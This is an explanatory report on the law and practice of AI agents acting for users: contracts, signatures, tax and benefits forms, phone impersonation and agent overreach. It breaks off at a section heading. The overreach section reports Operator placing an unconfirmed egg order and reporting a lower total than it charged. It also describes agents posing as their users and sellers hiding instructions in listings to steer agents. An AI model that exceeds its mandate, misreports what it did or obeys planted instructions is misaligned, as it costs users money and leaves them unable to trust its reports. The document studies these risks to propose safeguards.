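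Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that she did not expect it. This rule is close to Mance's approach and might have helped Quoine's customers, but like his test, it would not help with the $640 ticket.

The optional article applies "unless otherwise agreed", which weakens its protection for consumers. An airline could exclude it in its standard terms, and the AI agent would accept the exclusion with the same click that caused the problem. UNCITRAL leaves consumer protection law in place, so a country that enacts the article should make sure its consumer law blocks such a clause.

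In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for businesses, but the institute had not approved the May version. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws.

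American statutes have changed less. In March 2026 the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* still had the 1999 wording on electronic agents. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA, announced seven new projects in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, but none of them covers AI agents.

Private groups may move faster. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* discusses a project to develop legal infrastructure for these contracts before disputes become common. According to Forkast, the association warns in a paper that click-to-accept agreements and disclosures were designed for humans and fail when an AI agent starts the transaction. The concern is fair, but the association runs arbitrations, so it has an interest in which dispute clauses agents accept.

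### European signature levels

Under UETA, a typed name, a click and a cryptographic signature can count equally as signatures if the signer intended to sign. The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 instead recognizes three levels of electronic signature.

An ordinary electronic signature can be as simple as a click, and a court cannot reject it merely because it is electronic. An advanced signature must identify the signer, reveal any later change to the text, and use a signing key that the signer can keep under their sole control with a high level of confidence. A qualified signature also requires a certificate from a supervised company and a certified signing device. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU.

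An AI agent can click to accept terms, but it probably cannot make an advanced electronic signature for the user if it can use her signing key at any time, because she no longer has sole control of the key. The agent could still prepare the document and ask her to release the key for that document with a code or a fingerprint. Companies can apply an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. An agent's provider could seal the agent's messages, but the seal would not be the user's signature.

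Most consumer purchases need only an ordinary signature, but national law sometimes requires a higher level. In Germany, for instance, when a statute requires a signed document, a qualified signature is normally the only electronic substitute. A user should never give an agent the codes for her qualified signature, because it could then produce documents that look exactly as if she had signed them herself.

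### Terms hidden in the flight purchase

Suppose one of the user's approved airlines sells a refundable ticket to Denver for $565, or for $540 with a free trial of its fare club. After 30 days the trial becomes a $99 annual membership. The club's terms also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The agent chooses the lower price and clicks "I agree". The user saves $25 now and pays $99 next month, after her mandate has expired. Her ban on paid extras did not clearly rule out the trial, because it was free when the agent bought the ticket.

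American courts usually enforce online terms if the page gives reasonably clear notice of them and the customer clearly shows that she agrees. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause partly because the notice was in tiny gray print. An AI agent reads such print as easily as large text, so a company could argue that the agent noticed the clause. If the agent were a human representative, the law would often treat the representative's knowledge as the customer's.

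Courts should judge the page as a human visitor would see it, whether a person or an agent clicked. Otherwise a seller could put unwelcome terms where only software would find them and claim to have told the customer. On this approach, the arbitration clause probably binds the user if the page displayed it clearly, because she should not be better off than someone who clicks without reading. But if the airline's website stops her from saving or printing the terms, the airline cannot enforce them against her under UETA.

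The renewal is easier to challenge. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires a seller to disclose the terms of an automatic renewal clearly, obtain the customer's "express informed consent" before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A click by an agent that never mentioned the renewal is poor evidence that she gave informed consent. Her argument is stronger if the agent identified itself rather than posing as her, because the airline then knew that a human might not have seen the offer.

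### When an agent may accept

As with other approvals, the mandate should settle common terms in advance and save the user's attention for the rest:

1. **Save the terms.** The agent keeps a dated copy, including any linked pages. If the website prevents this, it stops and tells the user.
2. **Check who must sign.** The user signs personally if the law or the counterparty requires it, as with a will, a notarized document, a qualified signature or a declaration under penalty of perjury. She should also sign loans, leases and legal settlements herself, because they are costly to undo.
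3. **Look for terms that cost money later or give up a right.** These include automatic renewals, cancellation fees, arbitration clauses, wider use of her data, and a power to change the contract without notice. The agent follows the mandate if it covers the term. If not, it shows her the original wording, a short explanation and the price of any alternative without that term.
4. **Accept routine terms.** The agent may click if the purchase fits the mandate and the previous steps raised no problem. For the Denver flight, it could buy the $565 ticket without waking her, provided that the airline's ordinary terms contain nothing she has not already approved.
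5. **Record the acceptance.** The record shows whether the agent or the user agreed, and to which version. The agent then sends her a copy with any deadline for canceling.

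## Dealing with government offices

Government offices often recognize only their own forms of authority. A user's brother may hold a power of attorney that her bank must accept, yet have no authority over her Social Security payments. An AI agent cannot hold any of these official roles, but it can do much of the reading and drafting that they involve.

### Tax records and tax disputes

Suppose the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) bills a user for tax on $1,200 of interest income that it says her 2024 return left out. She wants her AI agent to check whether the IRS is right and, if it isn't, to get the bill withdrawn. The IRS has a separate form for each of these tasks.

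Form 8821 lets a taxpayer authorize someone else to see her tax information. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8821* (2021), she can name any individual, company or other organization. She has to list the type of tax and the years, and the IRS sends back forms that say "All years". She cannot name a program, but she could name an AI agent's provider, and the agent could then compare the IRS's figure with her bank statement. The provider could not speak for her, argue her case or appoint another company in its place. If the provider used or shared the records without her permission, she could sue.

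A taxpayer can use Form 2848, the IRS's own power of attorney, to appoint someone to argue her case. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021) allow her to name only individuals who are eligible to practice before the agency. These include lawyers, accountants and close relatives such as siblings. Her representative can see her records, dispute a tax bill and sign most agreements with the IRS for her. Neither an AI agent nor its provider can take this role. If her representative wants to retrieve her records through a private company's software, she must also tick a separate box on the form. An AI agent that retrieved them through such a company would need the same permission.

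The IRS may also accept a power of attorney on another form if it meets the agency's requirements. But the IRS will not enter it in the database its employees use to look up taxpayers' representatives unless someone attaches a completed Form 2848.

Signing a tax return is harder to delegate than preparing one. Another person may sign for a taxpayer only if the taxpayer is ill or injured, has been outside the United States for at least 60 days before the filing deadline, or has the IRS's permission for another good reason. The IRS (1996) wrote in an early edition of its guide to representation that anyone may prepare a return, and a federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that preparing returns is not practice before the agency.

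| Task | Form the user needs | What the AI agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare her return | None | Draft it from documents she supplies |
| Look up her IRS records | Form 8821, naming the provider | Retrieve and explain them |
| Answer the notice herself | None | Draft her letter and collect the evidence |
| Have someone argue her case | Form 2848, naming an eligible person | Help that person prepare |
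| Have someone else sign her return | Form 2848, in the three situations above | Draft the return |
| Have a helper receive her refund | Neither form allows it | Nothing |

The user probably doesn't need a form for the missing interest. She can download her records, have the AI agent check them, and sign the letter it drafts.

### Social Security benefits

The Social Security Administration distinguishes between helping someone win benefits and managing the money afterward. A power of attorney is not enough for either.

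*Social Security* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, traces the rule on managing benefits to the Treasury, which does not accept a general power of attorney for cashing recurring benefit checks. The Treasury gave two reasons in 2004: a general power is easier to abuse, and a special power, written for these payments, must state that it does not transfer the right to receive them. The Social Security Act also generally bars anyone except the beneficiary or an approved payee from controlling the payments.

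That approved person is a representative payee. The agency appoints one only after deciding that the beneficiary cannot manage her benefits. Her brother would apply on Form SSA-11, prove his identity and usually attend an in-person interview. The agency checks whether he has a serious criminal record or has misused benefits before, and decides whether appointing him is in her best interest. His power of attorney counts in his favor as a sign that she trusts him.

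A representative payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, save what is left and keep records. According to the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Representative Payees*, he may not put the money in his own account or charge the beneficiary for his work. An AI agent could sort receipts, warn the payee about a low balance and draft any report the agency requests, but he would still have to decide what the beneficiary needs.

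An organization can also be a payee, so the ban on appointing software does not rule out an AI company. But only government agencies and nonprofit community organizations that meet further conditions may charge a fee, so a commercial provider has little reason to apply.

A user who can still manage her money cannot have a representative payee just for convenience, but she can tell Social Security in advance whom she would prefer if she ever needs one. She should do this and also sign a durable power of attorney, since neither replaces the other.

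A claims representative helps with an application or appeal and does not manage the benefits. Under the Social Security Administration's *Appointment of a Representative* (2025), the claimant must appoint a registered individual on Form SSA-1696. The representative may be a lawyer or another qualified person, and the agency must authorize any fee. To end the appointment, the claimant sends a signed and dated notice naming the representative (SSA, *Forms SSA-1696 Appointment, Revocation, and Withdrawal*, 2025). In a disability case, an AI agent may be most useful for organizing years of medical records for the representative.

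### A benefits form from login to submission

Suppose the user has a back injury and applies online for disability benefits. She and her AI agent could divide the work like this:

1. **Identity proofing: the user.** She opens an account with Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service, and photographs her driver's license. Login.gov compares the details with state records, and some agencies also require a photograph of her face.
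2. **Login: the user.** She enters her passphrase and a one-time code from her phone.
3. **Drafting: the AI agent.** It collects her jobs, doctors and medicines from documents she has chosen. It records where each answer came from and leaves a blank where it found nothing.
4. **Review: the user.** She checks every answer, starting with dates and amounts that the agent had to infer.
5. **Declaration and submission: the user.** She reads the statement that the information is true and submits the form herself.
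6. **Follow-up: the AI agent.** It saves a copy with the confirmation number and reminds her of deadlines.

The first two steps protect her password and also keep her within the Social Security Administration's rules. The agency forbids anyone to create an account for another person "even if you have that person's written permission". The ban also covers payees and claims representatives. On its *Account FAQs & Help* page, the agency tells customers not to share an account even with a spouse. As at a bank, a one-time code is weaker evidence that she is the one signing in if her AI agent can read her text messages.

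For the third step, the cautious method is for the agent to draft the answers in a separate document and for her to copy them into the form. This is slower than letting the agent type on the agency's website, but it avoids giving the agent an open session in which it could submit the form or change the account that receives her benefits.

### Who answers for a false statement

Suppose a user worked part-time until June, but her AI agent writes on a form that she stopped working on March 1 because her pay stubs went to an e-mail account it could not access. She submits the form without noticing the error.

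A user who signs a benefits form that her agent filled in is responsible for what it says. If she signs a federal declaration under penalty of perjury, she can generally be prosecuted for a false statement only if she knew it was false. Even after an honest mistake, she may have to repay benefits she should not have received. Social Security can sometimes waive repayment if she was not at fault, but that is harder to show if she never read the form.

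The US Tax Court took a similar view of ordinary software in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000). A taxpayer blamed his tax program for an error, and the court said that such a program is only as good as the information its user enters. That reasoning fits an AI agent less well, because the agent may have found the wrong date itself. But its user knew when she stopped working and had the chance to correct the date.

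Letting the agent make the declaration would not protect her. In a typical declaration, the signer states that she has examined the information, and if she has not, that statement is untrue even when every answer is right. Social Security's regulations also require competent adults to sign their own applications if they are physically able. If she later argued that the click was not hers, she might escape blame for the false date but lose the application and its filing date, which affects how far back her benefits go.

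The user should make the final declaration after properly reviewing the answers. A useful review screen would show "Last day worked: March 1, from your March pay stub" and ask whether the user has earned anything since. That question is much more likely to expose an error than a request to confirm forty answers at once.

### The American government's own assistant

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that answers questions about federal services. It could not file applications at launch (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). The site promises forms, applications and renewals by early 2027 (Scribner, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, 2026). President Trump also signed an executive order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to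 it (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, 2026).

The General Services Administration's *Rules of Use* for Login.gov already set terms for this delegation. A user can authorize America.gov to submit an application or check its status. She gives permission separately for each agency's application and each set of actions, and she can withdraw it in her Login.gov account. America.gov can act only while she is signed in and using it.

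These limits are sensible and resemble a good mandate, but they apply only to the government's own assistant. The same rules prohibit automated access to Login.gov, including automated logins and form submissions, with no exception for an AI agent the user has chosen. During identity proofing, Login.gov also monitors how people type and move the mouse, partly to detect automation. A user who breaks the rules can lose her account.

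The ban covers Login.gov itself but does not clearly cover an agency's own pages after the user has logged in by hand. The agency's terms apply there. The Social Security Administration's *Terms of Service* warn that it may monitor users and that "unauthorized or improper use" can lead to penalties. Those words might cover use by an agent, so a user would be unwise to let one handle her disability claim.

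Losing a Login.gov account will soon matter more. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) orders federal agencies to offer Login.gov on nearly all public websites that require people to sign in. Vought issued the order on August 31, 2026, as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House. The most heavily used services have one year to comply and the rest have two, although an agency can give notice that it cannot comply.

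The order does little for people who act for others. It exempts websites that only these helpers use, and lets agencies decide whether to offer helpers Login.gov on shared sites. The order was a good opportunity to require a separate login for helpers, because without one some users will share their passwords.

A government assistant also has a conflict of interest in disputed cases, because the same government runs America.gov and decides whether to pay the user's claim. Scribner found that the chatbot declined to give tax or legal advice, so someone appealing a denied claim would still want outside help.

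### Helpers and software in Britain and the EU

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives people who act for a taxpayer their own logins, so it can see who is acting. An accountant requests access, the client approves it, and the accountant then works from a professional account. A friend or relative can become a "trusted helper" and deal with parts of the taxpayer's affairs online. Both arrangements are for people and firms, not software acting in its own name.

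HMRC has a separate route for software. Since April 2026, most sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 a year in income from self-employment and property have had to send quarterly updates through compatible programs. The taxpayer signs in to HMRC and approves the program through OAuth, and the permission lasts 18 months unless she withdraws it. After the tax year ends, she or her accountant must declare that the information is correct and complete.

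HMRC's arrangement for approved software is close to what an AI agent needs. HMRC can identify which program is connecting and block it, and a person is still responsible for the result. An AI model could prepare the quarterly figures inside an approved program without any new kind of legal authority. The American system has no equally general way for people to use software of their choice to draft and submit a benefits claim.

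The EU is developing a digital identity wallet that should let people prove they may act for someone else. A 2024 regulation requires each member state to offer a wallet by late December 2026, so in early December users could not yet count on having one. The regulation covers people who represent another person or a company, and it requires member states to make it possible to check powers and mandates to represent others against official records. A brother could eventually show a benefits office his own identity and his sister's authorization together.

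National law still decides who may represent whom, and the wallet does not make software eligible to act as a representative. The regulation also puts the wallet under its user's sole control. An AI agent could therefore prepare a request, but the user should approve it herself, as with an advanced signature.

### Appointment bots

Public offices have good reason to distrust automated booking when appointments are scarce. In March 2025 the US embassy in India canceled about 2,000 visa appointments that it said bots had made. In November 2025 the British government announced that only learner drivers would be able to book their own driving tests. The rule would exclude instructors as well as companies that had used bots to book slots and resell them.

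A learner's own AI agent that books a single test does much less harm than a reseller's bot, but the website cannot easily tell them apart. The agent may also check for cancellations every few seconds, which gives it an advantage over people who look twice a day. A fairer policy than banning automation would tie each appointment to a verified person, forbid transfers and offer canceled slots through a waiting list. Resellers would then have nothing to sell, and checking constantly would not help anyone get a place.

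### Help with forms and the risk of mass filing

Official delegation often works badly for the people who would gain most from AI agents. A 2016 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that only about 9 percent of retirees aged 70 or older with dementia had a representative payee. Many other people can make their own decisions but struggle with long forms because of pain, poor eyesight or a second job. They do not qualify for a payee and may not know anyone who could represent them. They might apply only if an AI agent could read the questions aloud and find the right documents.

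A strict ban on automation harms disabled users most. Someone who cannot use a mouse may ask an AI agent to click for her, one command at a time, and a system that looks for unusual mouse movements might mistake her for a bot. Login.gov offers no alternative to its standard identity checks. Vought's order lets agencies keep other sign-in methods for people whom Login.gov serves poorly, and they should do so for these users.

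An AI agent is less suitable for someone who no longer understands what she is declaring. Social Security presumes that adults can manage their own benefits unless it has information suggesting otherwise. A confused application might have prompted an employee to ask whether she needed a representative payee, someone who manages benefits on her behalf, but a fluent one written by software could hide the problem. Her family should tell the agency about her difficulty themselves.

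Fraud is the main argument against letting agents deal with government offices. Software can file a thousand claims almost as easily as one, which gives criminals with stolen identities a strong incentive to use it. Login.gov keeps encrypted copies of identity documents for more than a year because agencies sometimes discover identity fraud long afterward. Requiring strong identity proofing and a personal declaration makes mass fraud harder while still letting software draft the answers.

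Honest users can also overwhelm an office. If AI agents make applying easy, more eligible people will apply, and waiting times may grow. The law entitles those people to the money, which is a reason to hire staff or simplify the form. Repeated errors are more worrying. If a popular AI agent misinterprets a question about household income, thousands of applications could contain the same mistake within days. If the form asked for the name of the drafting software, the office could spot the pattern, warn the provider and contact the applicants before paying them the wrong amount.

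## Impersonation: agents posing as users and impostors posing as agents

An honest AI agent may pose as its user because the counterparty gives it no other way to act for that user. Criminals may also pose as a customer's AI agent now that counterparties have started dealing with such agents, and a clerk on the phone may be unable to tell the two kinds of caller apart. If agents had a proper way to identify themselves, honest ones would have no reason to pretend, but this would not stop criminals.

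### Why helpers log in as someone else

Most of the evidence on borrowed logins concerns human helpers. *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States* (Foong, Zakaria and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 657 American adults. About 49 percent had helped another adult with online medical or financial accounts. Roughly a third of these helpers had no authorized access of their own, though that third includes people who only sat beside the owner while she logged in. About 10 percent of everyone surveyed had logged in with the owner's username and password, and about 7 percent had used an account when the owner was absent, which are clearer signs of impersonation.

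Formal proxy access to patients' accounts is rare. *Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. Six of those studies counted registered helpers for adult patients, and each found them on fewer than 3 percent of accounts.

Salmi, Peereboom and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved*, describe a study of 752,551 portal messages at one health system. Only 0.7 percent came from a helper's own login. The researchers read 3,000 of the messages and found that someone other than the patient had clearly written 7.4 percent, based on wording such as "John needs a refill". They could not identify the writer of another 8.9 percent. This method would miss an AI agent that writes "I need a refill".

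Registering a helper can be slow or impossible. One of Salmi's coauthors, a physician, tried to get access to his mother's portal through a computer, a phone app and the clinic's staff, but never managed to log in fully. His aunt's health system used the same software vendor but let her add him online easily. Salmi had two weeks to prepare for brain surgery, and her hospital, two hours away, required an ink signature to register her husband. She had the portal send its alerts to his e-mail address instead.

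Hospital staff often recommend sharing a patient portal password. Researchers led by Celine Latulipe phoned 102 American hospitals, posing as the daughter of an elderly patient. They asked about password sharing at 94 of them, and staff at 42 endorsed it, according to The Rheumatologist. The University of Manitoba's *Security and privacy risks with patient portal accounts in US hospitals* notes that this advice broke the hospitals' own terms of service. Staff recommended sharing at 23 of the 69 hospitals that had proxy accounts, compared with 19 of the 25 that did not, Physician's Weekly reports.

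Publicity alone does not seem to help much. Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025), in *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals*, studied 16,005 patients aged 65 or older at three health systems that spent a year promoting separate logins for helpers. Among patients without a registered helper, 0.7 percent added one in the six months before the campaign and 0.6 percent did in the six months after it. Of 91 helpers who answered a survey, 48 used the patient's login, 31 used their own and 12 used either. Only 15 percent of those invited to take the survey responded, so the survey proportions are a rough guide.

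The health system with the most registered helpers warned people who wrote under a patient's login that it might deactivate the account. It was also a geriatric service, where more patients need help, so the warning may not explain why it had more registered helpers. AI agents have a stronger reason than relatives to borrow passwords, because these portals cannot register software.

### What a borrowed login hides

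Suppose a patient's AI agent uses her password to request a refill on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody changes her delivery address. Both actions appear in the pharmacy's log under her name. If she denies changing the address, the pharmacy cannot tell from the log whether she forgot, the agent made a mistake or a thief logged in. If the agent had its own login, the pharmacy could at least tell whether the change came through the agent's account.

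A shared password also gives the helper too much access. *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* (Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who wants a helper to request refills but not read her doctor's notes. With her password, the helper can do both. If she uses the same password at her bank, the helper could get into that account too.

To cut off an agent that has her password, a user has to change the password. That also locks out her brother if he uses the same login, and it may not end a session the agent has already opened.

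When an agent poses as its user, the counterparty cannot choose to refuse it or treat it differently. Wolff and colleagues observe that clinicians may also write less candidly if they don't know who will read their messages. A clinic cannot tell who answered a health questionnaire, so an AI agent that fills one in from old records could mislead a doctor who thinks the patient described her own symptoms.

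A break-in at a provider that stores passwords could also expose thousands of users, doing much more harm than a relative who loses one password.

### Agents on the telephone

AI agents can now make the same kinds of phone calls as a human helper. Since November 2026, American subscribers paying at least $20 a month have been able to ask Muse to phone businesses for them (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, suggested using it to call a cable company or the Department of Motor Vehicles (Сизов, 2026, *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США*). Google's Gemini can also wait on hold and speak to businesses.

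SpaceX's Grok Bot calls from temporary phone numbers to negotiate bills and book appointments, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A clerk cannot match a temporary number to the one in a customer's file, but even a matching number would prove little because callers can fake their caller ID.

An agent can easily pose as its user on the phone. Staff may ask "Am I speaking to Ms. Reyes?", and the agent only has to say yes. If it can read her e-mail, it may also be able to answer security questions about her first school or her last payment.

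Providers have a commercial reason to make their agents sound human. Teng Ren, whose company sells a calling service named CALL-E, says in LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026) that a restaurant host will hang up if unnatural timing reveals that the caller is an agent. CALL-E requires the user's approval before each call, which protects the user but does not tell the host who is calling. A competing service, Hai Call, announces that it is an AI and never poses as the user (Foroudian, *Hai AI phone call assistant*, 2026). Hai Call is still in testing, so there is little evidence of how often people refuse to talk to it.

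A human voice doesn't prove that the user is calling. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in September Meta tested Muse calls made by people in a call center. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) adds that Meta turned the experiment on for half of its employees, some of whom warned about sensitive information. On a pharmacy call, the contractor would learn the patient's name, date of birth and medicine. A provider should get the patient's permission before letting a contractor make that call.

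### What the law requires callers to disclose

American robocall law partly covers these calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need consent before using such a voice to call a cell phone or a home, but usually not to call a business landline. Calling a small pharmacy that uses a cell phone therefore carries more legal risk than calling a chain store on a landline.

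FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number. They do not expressly require the caller to disclose that it is an AI, though the FCC proposed requiring this in 2024. State disclosure laws mostly address businesses that use AI to deal with consumers. Utah's, for instance, requires a business to disclose its AI when a consumer clearly asks, but it does not clearly help a clerk who receives a call from a consumer's agent.

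Posing as the user is riskier than failing to disclose that the caller is an AI. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 makes it unlawful to obtain another person's bank information by making a false statement to the bank's staff. Congress had con artists in mind, but a provider whose agent claims to be the customer might break the rule even if the customer approved the call.

Some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded. Grok Bot's terms make users responsible for following recording and robocall laws, according to PYMNTS. Few users will know which state the clerk is in, so the provider should have its agent ask for consent on every call.

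Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is more direct. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. Otsuka and colleagues date the Act's transparency duties to August 2026. The article does not distinguish between customers and staff, so it should also protect a pharmacist who answers a call from a patient's AI agent.

### A refill call

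Suppose Ana Reyes asks her agent, from a provider called Northline, to refill her lisinopril. When a pharmacy clerk answers, the agent says, "Hello, I'm an AI agent from Northline, calling for your patient Ana Reyes. I'd like to transcribe this call. Is that all right?" The clerk agrees and asks what Ms. Reyes needs. The agent replies, "A refill of prescription 4417, for pickup. I don't need any medical information." The clerk asks for her date of birth, sees that two refills remain, and says, "We'll text her when it's ready."

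The agent then asks whether a courier may collect the tablets. "I'll check with her," the clerk replies, and calls Ms. Reyes on the number in her file. She confirms the courier's name, and the clerk adds it to the order.

The clerk was right to treat these requests differently. An unwanted refill makes some work for the pharmacy, but a mistake about the courier could give the medicine to a thief. The clerk should also call Ms. Reyes if the agent asks for a list of her other medicines.

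A bank should not ask an agent its security questions. It can instead ask the customer to join the call or approve the request in the bank's app. A government office should check whether its rules let someone speak on another person's behalf. If they do not, the agent can still ask general questions about forms and deadlines.

### Stolen tokens, false brands and cloned voices

A criminal who steals an agent's access token can use the permissions the customer gave the real agent. In August 2025, criminals stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use on their websites, and used them to copy data from the companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers counted more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. Checking the agent's software might not reveal such a theft, because a thief can use the token without changing the agent. Tying the token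 to a secret key makes a stolen token much harder to use elsewhere.

A fake agent app can trick a user into handing over her passwords, and a hostile program can fool a shop by giving the name of a well-known agent. In 2025 Google's researchers described criminals who advertised fake AI video tools on social media to spread malicious software. An errand agent would be a better disguise, because some genuine ones also ask for passwords, which makes a fake request look more normal.

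Cloned voices let a criminal pose as the user, a relative or an employee of the provider. In mid-2025 an impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress with AI-generated messages that imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and style. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time. Listeners recognized AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, so a clerk should not rely on how a caller sounds.

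Losses to false AI agents are hard to estimate. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that figure does not separate scams involving false AI agents from other impostor scams.

Khoury and Cerda (2026), in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, warn that a criminal could also fake the approval that gives an agent its authority. If a cloned voice persuades a bank to authorize the criminal's agent, every credential the bank then issues will be genuine. They recommend checking for deepfakes when a customer approves an agent, and sharing information about agents that commit fraud. The gap is real, although Pindrop sells voice-fraud detection and so has an interest in the first recommendation.

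| Warning sign | Defense |
|---|---|
| The caller offers a number for confirming the request | Call the customer on the number already on file |
| Someone changes the phone number or address, then quickly asks for money or medicine | Contact the customer at the old number or address, and wait |
| A familiar voice urgently asks for a payment to a new account | Hang up and call that person back |
| A program gives a well-known brand name but cannot sign its requests | Refuse account access and check with the provider |
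| A known agent suddenly downloads far more data than usual | Suspend its token and ask the user |
| An app asks for a bank password or a one-time code | Close it and open the bank's own app or website |

Calling the customer back can work even when the clerk can't detect a fake voice, because a criminal who imitates her perfectly may still not have her phone. But a thief who persuades a phone company to move her number to a new device will receive the call. Her own AI agent might also answer and only repeat the same claim to the clerk. For large payments, approval through the bank's app on a device she has used before is better evidence.

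### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Counterparties want to know when they are dealing with an agent so that they can limit what they disclose, spot fraud and trace mistakes. Users have reason to worry that companies will use this information to block their agents, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over identification shows. Users may also pay more. For example, a cable company might offer a discount to a customer who sounds ready to leave but refuse it to software that negotiates every month. There is less evidence for higher prices than for blocking, and a company could equally offer agents lower prices because they compare so many competitors.

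Businesses also worry about the volume of calls. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, expects agents to increase demand on phone lines as well as on websites. He asks whether British services might have to accept them as a "reasonable adjustment" for disabled people under the Equality Act 2010, and fears that some users would abuse such a right. American disability rules already require businesses to answer calls made through relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the business and a person who has difficulty hearing or speaking. Unlike a relay operator, an AI agent chooses what to say, but banning agents could affect someone who cannot use the phone in much the same way as refusing relay calls.

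An agent that phones on its user's behalf should be required to say that it is an agent. A clerk decides what to reveal partly based on who seems to be listening, so an agent that poses as its user can cause the clerk to expose private information. But the agent need not reveal everything about its user, such as the most she will pay. In return, a pharmacy that accepts refill requests from anyone with a prescription number should accept them from an agent that identifies itself. If agents tie up its phone lines, the pharmacy can give them a separate number or an online form.

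## Overreach: agents that do more than they were told

An AI agent can identify itself honestly, hold a valid mandate and still buy something its user never asked for. It can also stay within its limits and choose badly, as with the overpriced $599 fare. Both kinds of mistake have the same causes, and the right remedy depends on which cause led to the mistake.

### Four causes and the traces they leave

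An unclear instruction leaves the agent to guess. Suppose a user tells her agent to "keep me stocked" with coffee, and it buys a six-month supply because the price has dropped. The record shows a purchase that fits one reasonable reading of her words. Agents can also misread the same phrase repeatedly. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks. When asked to spend "around" a certain amount, agents spent too little 36 percent of the time, apparently because they took the figure as a maximum.

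A model can make errors even when the instruction is clear and the web page is accurate. In early 2025, newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to find him a cheaper internet plan. He wrote in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that Operator reported a plan at $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than the $68 he was already paying. In such a case, a saved copy of the page contradicts the agent's report. Newer models still get details like these wrong. *PAUSE* (2026) found that strong models did noticeably worse on quantities, vouchers and balances than on shopping tasks overall.

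Manipulation starts with a seller or a website. For example, a shoe seller might hide instructions in a product description for agents to rank its shoes first. The record then shows that the agent read that listing before making a choice that doesn't match the user's request. The agent should keep a copy of the page, because the seller can delete the instructions afterward.

Overreach is hardest to detect when it is caused by a provider whose interests differ from the user's. Suppose an airline pays the provider a commission, and the agent buys that airline's $590 ticket instead of an equally good one for $560. The record shows an ordinary purchase within the limit. Somebody could find the pattern only by comparing many errands or giving the same task to a competitor's agent.

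There is little public evidence of providers steering agents' purchases to help particular sellers, but it would be easy to do. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model substantially changed which products it bought from an unchanged catalog, shifting its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. Nothing suggests that Google meant to help any seller, but users would be just as unlikely to notice a change that a provider made for that purpose.

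### The $31 eggs

Fowler also had Operator look for the cheapest dozen eggs he could get delivered. He gave it his address and logged in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

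Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip and fees for priority, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68. Fowler had asked only for a search, and he had let Operator add eggs to the cart so that it could check a price. The purchase therefore looks more like a model error than the result of an unclear instruction.

OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but Operator placed this order without it. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and said it was introducing stricter confirmation requirements. But the confirmation step depended on the same model that made the error, and nothing outside the model stopped the order. Instacart received the order from Fowler's own account, and the saved card worked.

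Operator was a research preview, and an OpenAI employee admitted to AARP that it "fails miserably at a lot of things". Few public reports describe a failed errand in this much detail. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a far more serious case of overreach, but the agents involved were working on cybersecurity problems, not running errands.

### How buying agents perform in tests

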